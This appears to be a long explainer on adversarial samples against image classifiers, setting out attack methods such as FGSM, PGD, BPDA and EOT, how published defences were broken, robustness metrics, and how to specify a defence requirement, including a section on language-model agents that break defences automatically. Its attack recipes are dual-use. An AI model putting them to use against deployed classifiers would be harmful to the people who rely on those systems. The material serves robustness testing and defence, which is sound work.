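# Defending deep learning models against adversarial samples, and writing the defence requirement

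## Adversarial samples and the measures of a defence

An adversarial sample is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Usually, the attacker makes small changes to a photograph's pixels, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class while a person still recognises it easily. The attacker changes only the input, not the model. Security researchers call this an evasion attack, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite stop signs that a model classified as speed-limit signs and people in glasses whom a recognition system identified as someone else.

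A defence is a change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that lets the model answer adversarial samples correctly more often. Many defences have been published, but their record is poor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing. A claim such as "90% accurate under attack" means little unless the reader knows which attack was used, how large a change it made to the inputs, and what the 90% is a percentage of.

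### From an image to a label

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. Each colour image in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 numbers. Software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function that turns the list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. In a deep neural network, the function consists of many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear operation to the sums.

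Training sets the weights. For each labelled picture, a loss function, L, measures how badly the scores fit the true label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning its rate of change with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation, applied to the input, gives an attacker almost everything they need. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels, while holding the weights fixed, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would make the model's answer worse.

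### The papers of 2013 and 2014

As Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers had shown by 2004 that adversarial samples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find them for neural networks.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malware in PDF files. Their classifier computes a score for each file and labels the file legitimate if the score is negative and malicious otherwise. The attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it in small steps, following the gradient to lower the score. If a step takes the file more than a set distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker keeps lowering the score after the label changes, because a defender could stop a sample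 that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Removing content from a PDF is not feasible, so the attacker can only add it. Even with this limit, the detectors proved easy to evade.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks that recognise images and coined the name "adversarial examples". Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, use "adversarial samples" to mean the same thing. Given a picture and a wrong label, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value valid. They altered a series of ordinary pictures, by amounts a viewer can hardly see, so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every one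 an ostrich.

The paper's comparison with random noise is perhaps more telling. Handwritten digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, are hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Testing a model on noisy pictures therefore tells a developer very little about how it will behave under attack. Digits altered to fool one linear classifier also fooled a second one with a different training setting, which had an error rate of 87.1% on them, compared with 5.0% under random noise of the same size.

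*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely non-linear, as early explanations had proposed. In a linear function of very many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. The paper's example was an image of a panda that GoogLeNet, another image network, classified as a gibbon after a change to each pixel about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

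### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the attacker's aims formally. Let C(x) be the label the classifier gives an input x, let y be the true label, and let x′ be the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker chooses. Which errors matter depends on the product. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may worry about malicious files that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless files flagged as malicious.

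Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, through gray-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Keeping the model on a server to limit attackers to black-box access offers little protection, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also prepare samples on a substitute model and use them against the real one. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries, as the minimum to assume. An attacker with such knowledge can mount an adaptive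 attack, which is designed against the particular defence.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, as measured by a norm. If δ is the list of changes, one per input value, the L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, max |δᵢ|, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once by up to ε. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make many small changes or one large one.

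*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each value to change by up to eight levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the pixel's green and blue values may each change by the same amount. A red value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must remain a valid image; *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the clipping that enforces this.

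If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move by the full eight levels, the L2 length of the change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets every value shift by a little over two levels, or a single value by 127. "ε = 0.5" therefore defines a budget only when the norm and the pixel scale are given with it. Budgets also have an upper limit. An attacker who may move every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform gray, as Mądry and colleagues point out, and then no classifier can tell the pictures apart.

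Norms describe real attacks only loosely. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case study of a commercial phishing detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign that they had used gradients or optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use, arguing that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic attacks, so a developer whose attackers put stickers on road signs needs a budget that describes stickers.

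### One step or many

Within an L∞ budget the quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and ∇ₓ L for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. Every pixel then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted version, which subtracts the step and replaces y with the attacker's chosen label t, so that the loss for t goes down.

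FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, but it is crude. The gradient describes the loss at the starting point, and a deep network's loss curves, so a direction that increases the loss at x may not increase it farther away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The error rate stayed at about 63 to 69% as the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 pixel levels.

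Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget when a step leaves it. For an L∞ budget, the projection is a simple clip, which *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) gives for each value: anything above xᵢ + ε becomes xᵢ + ε, and anything below xᵢ − ε becomes xᵢ − ε. A further clip keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Testers often start at a random point within the budget, run the attack several times and keep the worst outcome for each image.

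To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible change, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of images. The final losses lay close together, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. They allowed that isolated worse points might exist which PGD does not reach. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted change.

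### A linear case by hand

Three input values are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a classifier has the weights (0.5, −0.4, 0.6) and answers "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. It receives the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2), for which "yes" is correct. The score is

0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.22

The gradient of a linear score with respect to its input is the list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the two features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. A step of 0.1 per feature gives the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and a score of 0.25 − 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.07, which is still a "yes". A step of 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.7, 0.0) and a score of 0.20 − 0.28 + 0.00 = −0.08, so the label flips.

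The score falls by the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, here 1.5, so the label flips at a step size of 0.22 / 1.5, or about 0.147. FGSM is exact in this case because the gradient is the same everywhere, and PGD would reach the same point with more computation. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.2, only this one flips the label, which helps explain why random noise does so little harm.

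A step of 0.2 amounts to 51 of the 255 levels, which anyone would notice in a photograph. Photographs need a far smaller step because the effects on the score add up over the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that the score shifts by ε · m · n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight, while no pixel changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the average absolute weight is only 0.01, fifty times smaller than in the example, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and a step of 0.0072, less than two levels, is enough to cancel a score of 0.22. A model with more inputs may produce larger scores to begin with, but the attacker's change lines up with the weights sign for sign, and an ordinary picture does not.

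The effect also occurs in a real linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

### Counting the right answers

In a test of 1,000 images, a model might answer 940 correctly when they are unaltered, and still answer 700 of those correctly under the attack.

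| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| Robust accuracy | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Accuracy drop | 94% minus 70% | 24 points |
| Attack success rate | 240 of 940 | 25.5% |
| Accuracy on images first answered correctly | 700 of 940 | 74.5% |

Robust accuracy is calculated over all the test images, as Durgule (2026) also defines it in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. The 60 images that the model misclassified before any attack therefore count as failures too, because the attacker does not need to change them.

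The figure in the last row is 4.5 points higher than robust accuracy, although the model, the attack and the 700 images are the same. Both measures are in use under similar names. *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for the HEART software library for testing vision models, uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on samples that the model first predicted correctly. Research papers also differ. Carlini and colleagues note that some require the model to have classified the original image correctly and others do not. A requirement of "at least 72% accuracy under attack" must therefore state its denominator, because the example model would fail if all samples were counted and pass if only those it first predicted correctly were counted. The HEART page also lists clean accuracy minus "adversarial" accuracy as a sign of robustness. In the example this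 gives 19.5 points, whereas subtracting robust accuracy gives 24, because "adversarial" accuracy is a share of 940 images and clean accuracy is a share of 1,000.

Neither the drop in accuracy nor the attack's success rate is enough on its own to measure a defence. A second model might classify 800 images correctly when they are clean and 640 under attack. Its drop is 16 points, and the attack succeeds against 20% of the images it first got right. Both figures are better than the previous model's, yet it gives fewer correct answers with or without an attacker. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a drop of zero. Very small networks did this when Mądry and colleagues trained them to withstand PGD.

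A defence's clean-accuracy reduction is the clean accuracy of an undefended model minus that of the defended one. The accuracy drop compares one model with itself, with and without the attack. Durgule reports both for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing. An undefended network scored 91.6% clean and 0% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1. A network whose training included such attacks scored 86.0% clean and 73.0% under attack, a clean-accuracy reduction of 5.6 points and an accuracy drop of 13.0 points. Under attack at ε = 0.2, the second network scored 8.4%. This is a single-author preprint on one small architecture, and the exact numbers will not carry over to other models, but they show that robust accuracy at one perturbation budget can be a poor guide to robust accuracy at a larger one.

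The attack used in a test matters as much as the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and, under white-box attacks, 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with 7-step PGD and 45.8% with 20-step PGD. FGSM therefore lowered accuracy by 31.2 points, and 20-step PGD by 41.5. When they prepared the 7-step attack on a separately trained copy, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%. Carlini and colleagues say a test should not rely on FGSM alone.

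A test with several attacks should count an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on 200 of the 940 images, another succeeds on 180, and 140 of these images fall to both. The stronger attack alone leaves 740 correct answers, but the two together take 240, leaving the 700 shown in the table. Carlini and colleagues ask for this image-by-image count instead of the average for the best single attack, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image.

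Every figure so far depends on which attacks were tried, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy avoids this weakness by measuring the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and for which there is a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that no change within the budget alters the answer.

### The four parts of a requirement

A defence requirement turns these definitions into criteria that a developer can meet and a tester can check. It starts with the threat model: the attacker's aim, knowledge, and budget, including the budget's norm and pixel scale.

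Next it names the defence and its prerequisites, which are what the defence needs before it can be used, such as access to training, extra data, computing time or a known limit on the attacker. A company that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it must rule out defences that require retraining, however good their scores.

The measures come next, each with its denominator and pass mark. The parties set the pass marks before the test so that nobody can fit them to the result. For the model in the table, the pass marks might be a clean accuracy of at least 92% and a robust accuracy of at least 70%, both over all test images.

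The remaining part is the test, which specifies which images to use and how many, which attacks to run and with how many steps and restarts, and who will design the adaptive attack.

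## Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

A requirement has to specify who will design the adaptive attack, because adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences they were tried on. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Typically, the defenders had tested with attacks that work well on ordinary networks, and the defence had stopped those attacks from working. The model still made errors within the same perturbation budget, and an attacker could find them by searching differently.

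### How a defence can hide its errors

Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a second network to reproduce a first network's class probabilities instead of the bare labels. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that it fails against attacks that use optimisation to search for adversarial samples, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*, a single-author review of robustness testing.

A weak model can defeat a gradient attack if its gradients round to zero. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each class e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of those values over all classes. Distillation tends to push the scores far apart. Suppose the right class scores 110 more than every other class. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸, which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can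 hold, so the computer stores zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to change each pixel, so it leaves the image unchanged, even if changing pixels by two levels would cause an error.

An attacker who knows the model can divide all the scores by 100 before calculating the loss. The right class's lead shrinks from 110 to 1.1, so the wrong classes get sizeable probabilities again and the gradient becomes usable again. Dividing doesn't change the order of the scores, so a picture that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

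Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) define it as a state in which the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial samples. They too give a saturated softmax as an example, and they call gradient masking one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

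### The ICLR 2018 defences

The best-documented re-test covered papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. One of these proposed a method for detecting adversarial samples rather than a defence as such. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the re-test defeated six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model its own paper had chosen. Because the re-test covered every such paper at the conference, seven in nine is a fair measure of how that year's published defences held up.

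| Defence | Test images | Accuracy its authors reported under attack | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The attack limit was an L∞ change of 0.031, or eight pixel levels, in every row except input transformations, where the original paper had used an L2 measure. The 32.8% for random resizing counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it is not quite comparable with the other rows. Of the remaining masked defences, one that switches off neurons at random fell to 0% accuracy. Defense-GAN, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% and was the partial success for the attackers.

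The other two papers both used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial samples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the claimed level. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of eight levels, and a variant, cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at half that budget. Both teams had claimed less because they had tested with strong attacks that take many steps.

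### Getting past steps, random draws and long computations

The seven masked defences spoiled the gradient in different ways, and the remedies are general enough that testers still use them.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. A value of 0.69 has the same code, while 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The encoding is a step function, so its gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. An attack that backpropagates from the loss to the pixels therefore gets no usable gradient. The attacker can still change the code by moving a value across a threshold. For example, adding 0.031 to 0.68 gives 0.711, which changes the input to the network behind the encoding.

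To find such changes, the re-testers ran each picture forwards through the real defence and calculated the gradient backwards through a smooth ramp that resembles the staircase. They named the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA is simpler when the defence is a filter that cleans the picture before classification. A good filter returns nearly the picture it received, g(x) ≈ x, so the tester can assume a derivative of 1 and skip the filter on the backward pass. The gradient is then slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. The approximation is meant only for the backward pass. When the re-testers used it in both directions, the attack did many times worse against one defence and failed completely against another.

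Random components call for averaging. The defence by random resizing scales each picture to a side of between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at random to 331. A gradient calculated for one draw describes a version of the model that the attacker will probably not meet again. The tester therefore takes the average over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇ₓ L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ L(tₙ(x)) )

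Here t₁ to tₙ are n random draws of the transformation. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients for the defence that switches off neurons. The team that proposed random resizing had considered an attack over many draws and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only when the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

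PixelDefend illustrates the remaining difficulty, which is that a gradient passed back through a long chain of calculations tends to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The defence needs such a chain because it uses a generative network to move each picture towards a more probable one. The PixelDefend paper considered an attack on the whole system impractical for this reason and because of the computation required. BPDA avoids passing the gradient back through the chain, and it reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. If a defence maps pictures onto a restricted set, the attacker can instead search directly within that set. The mapping then leaves each candidate unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient through it.

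The 30% in the second row of the table is well above zero, but adversarial training alone gave about 50% at the same budget in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the model worse. During training, the defenders generated samples with their own comparatively weak attack, designed for the encoded inputs, and the model learned to withstand only that attack. A developer who adds a component to an adversarially trained model should compare the result with adversarial training alone. Comparing it only with an undefended model would have made this encoding look like an improvement.

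### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

Defenders responded by testing their own work with adaptive attacks. Hardly any defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The team then chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and circumvented them all. Most gave no protection, because the new attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline model. The team contacted the defenders beforehand, and they acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where nobody replied.

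All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues picked failed, but this is not a failure rate for the whole field. They picked defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They reported every defence they picked. For a tester, the more important finding is that the defenders' own adaptive attacks were inadequate, even though peer reviewers had accepted them.

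One of the thirteen defences masked its gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture alters which values are kept and makes the output jump, so the gradient on one side of the jump doesn't show what the output is on the other. For other defences, the problem was the attack used to test them. Some defenders reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence. Others chose a loss function that was a poor proxy for the attack's success, so even the picture with the highest loss could be one that the model still classified correctly.

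The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues began with plain gradient steps on a suitable loss, and added something only when that failed. When a defence had many parts, they attacked the one or two it relied on most. When a loss was hard to differentiate, they sometimes did better with an attack that only reads the model's outputs. All the techniques were already in the literature, but no single one would have been enough for all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The words "tested with an adaptive attack" therefore guarantee little in a written requirement. The developer also has to record what the attack targeted, what the testers tried before it, and why they stopped.

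### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test has the opposite merit of leaving the defender nothing to choose. Croce and Hein published one in 2020 under the name AutoAttack, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call it the de facto standard for benchmarking robustness. It runs four attacks in sequence:

- APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in training, and when progress stalls it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
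- APGD-DLR takes the same kind of steps on another loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. This divides one difference between class scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. The saturation that protected distilled networks has no effect on it.
- FAB, for fast adaptive boundary, looks for the smallest change that carries the picture into another class.
- Square Attack searches at random and keeps the changes that help. It reads only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not hinder it directly.

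AutoAttack needs no tuning because APGD sets its own step size and Croce and Hein fixed the remaining settings in advance. A defender therefore cannot accidentally weaken the test, for example by choosing a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran it on more than fifty defended models. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

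RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models by robust accuracy. Each ranking fixes the data set, the norm and the perturbation budget, such as L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. Two models in the same ranking were therefore tested with the same attacks at the same strength, which is seldom true of figures from two papers. A developer choosing among published models can start with these rankings.

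### Where the fixed suite overestimates

Like PGD, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The gap between this bound and the true worst-case accuracy depends on the norm, but much more on the defence.

Scionis and colleagues measured the first effect. They built ensembles from attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each picture. One set of these searches gives the model's accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes for four pictures are 2, 5, 9 and 12 pixel levels, for example, accuracy is 50% at a budget of eight levels and 25% at ten. They chose the mix of attacks using 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others with 1,000 pictures each. For L2 changes, the largest ensemble found robust accuracies 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's on average. In the worst case, AutoAttack measured 20.3% for an ImageNet model and the ensemble measured 15.5%.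 For L∞ changes, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

AutoAttack seems to come close to the best that current gradient attacks can do against an ordinary adversarially trained model under an L∞ budget. Scionis and colleagues point out that their study provides little evidence about models that mask their gradients, because every attack in it relies on gradients.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can also give a misleading ranking. When Scionis and colleagues repeated AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. A developer whose threat model uses a different budget from the leaderboard's should therefore test at their own budget and at a few larger ones.

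A tester also cannot judge robustness from how the loss changes during an attack. Durgule recorded the loss at each PGD step for the Fashion-MNIST network trained at a budget of 0.1 and for a second one trained at 0.2. When attacked at 0.1, they ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and their accuracies were also within three points of each other. When attacked at 0.2, the first almost collapsed, while the second kept 68.2% accuracy. The similar losses were therefore consistent with the accuracies at 0.1, but a smooth, slowly rising loss curve at one budget is no evidence of robustness at a larger one.

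Talluri cites two further gaps. Guo and colleagues wrote an attack for models in which one part of the loss has a much steeper gradient than the rest, which misdirects the search for adversarial samples. Their attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness, which can make its score misleading.

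### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The overestimate can be very large when a defence contains parts that AutoAttack's designers did not foresee. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere" and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for L∞ changes of 8/255. The defence needed no adversarial training and only one pass through the network per picture. An attack on the model that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that the model relied on the same features as people.

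The defence makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of the network and combines the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its k-th highest across the layers.

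Suppose that an attacker has altered a picture of a cat to fool the third of three layers, and that the layers give these scores for cat, dog and ship: (5, 3, 0), (4, 1, 2) and (0, 20, 1). A plain average would give cat 3, dog 8 and ship 1, so the model would answer "dog". CrossMax with k = 2 gives cat 0, dog −2 and ship −3, so the model still answers "cat". But the cat score stays at 0 as long as two layers rank cat first, so its gradient is zero. The dog score depends on the first layer alone, so its gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the second. The rule that protects the model when one layer is fooled therefore also hides the gradients an attacker would need to fool two.

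Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its authors' released code and then attacked it in stages. They tested 100 pictures from each collection.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
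| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came when they removed CrossMax, attacked the simpler model, and ran the resulting pictures through the full model. Combining this attack with a second one, picture by picture, left accuracy at 10.9% and 13.6%. The test used only 100 pictures, so the true CIFAR-10 figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, still far below 62%. The re-test covers only the released code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also reported higher scores for larger models with adversarial training added, which they had not published.

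Two existing checks would have exposed the problem earlier. One is to plot the loss around a picture. Zhang and colleagues did this and found many spikes that trap a gradient search, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. The other is a unit test, which replaces the last layer of the model with one trained so that every input has an adversarial sample nearby. An attack that misses some of these samples is too weak to evaluate the real model, and the attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

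An earlier version of the re-test, by Zhang and three colleagues, also had a fault. It ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort, who had designed the defence, found the error. In the corrected version, one program saves the finished adversarial samples and a separate one evaluates them against the original defence and data. Any contract that makes a payment or a release depend on an attack should require those saved files, so that both sides can measure every change themselves.

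### Attacks by software agents

Adaptive attacks are laborious because an expert has to study each defence. The AutoAdvExBench benchmark tests whether a language model could do this instead. An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and revise its own work, receives the paper describing a defence and the code implementing it, and must write a program that produces adversarial samples.

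To build their benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues filtered nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years down to 211 varied papers with a defence and public code. After a few hours' effort on each, they could run the code from only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. The rest usually failed because the code relied on outdated software or lacked documentation, and a developer who plans to adopt a published defence should allow for the same trouble. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course that had rewritten published defences as clean, simple exercises.

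In the preprint of March 2025, the agent that did best on the research defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Another agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. In the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, success on the research defences more than doubled while success on the exercises hardly changed, so testing only on the exercises would have missed most of the progress.

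These percentages do not measure how many of the defences are sound. The team may have run some defences with poor settings, and they warn that breaking a defence on the benchmark does not conclusively refute the underlying method. An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence that it is sound, since the models date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones are now available. The statement that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was about fixed procedures, not agents that read the paper and the code. A developer should expect attackers to have such agents, and can also use one for a cheap first attempt before paying an expert.

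The high performance claimed for language model defences also appears to drop under better tests. In one case that Talluri cites, a stronger test raised the attack success rate on a defended model from 2% to 50%.

### Warning signs

Most of the failures above showed signs in figures the defenders could have calculated, and in some cases had published. The first five checks below come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and the rest follow from the re-test by Zhang and colleagues.

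| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Let the attacker change every pixel without limit | Accuracy stays above zero |
| Raise the budget substantially | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Compare FGSM with PGD | The single step does more damage |
| Compare black-box attacks with white-box ones | A black-box attack does more damage |
| Try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget | Some succeed where the gradient attack failed |
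| Add steps and random draws to the attack | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Replace a suspect component, attack the simpler model and transfer the samples | Accuracy falls below the white-box result |
| Run the attack on a model with planted adversarial samples | The attack misses some of them |
| Measure the saved samples against the originals | Some exceed the budget |

One check is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. The attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so any accuracy that remains means that the attack has got stuck. Another check is to compare white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so it should never do worse. Thermometer encoding failed the second check in its own paper, where samples prepared on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack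 left it at 80%.

The first eight signs mean that the measured accuracy is too high, but they do not show by how much. The sign in the last row means that the attack makes the defence look worse than it is. Passing every check is weaker evidence than failing one, because Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every form of masking. The checks take little effort compared with an expert's adaptive attack, so a developer can run them first and send back a defence that fails before the attack begins.

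In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (September 2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They report 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and with 20 random draws. Some of their checks look sound. Accuracy under PGD falls gradually from 79.8% at 10 steps to 76.1% at 100, and Square Attack does less damage than the white-box test, as a black-box attack should.

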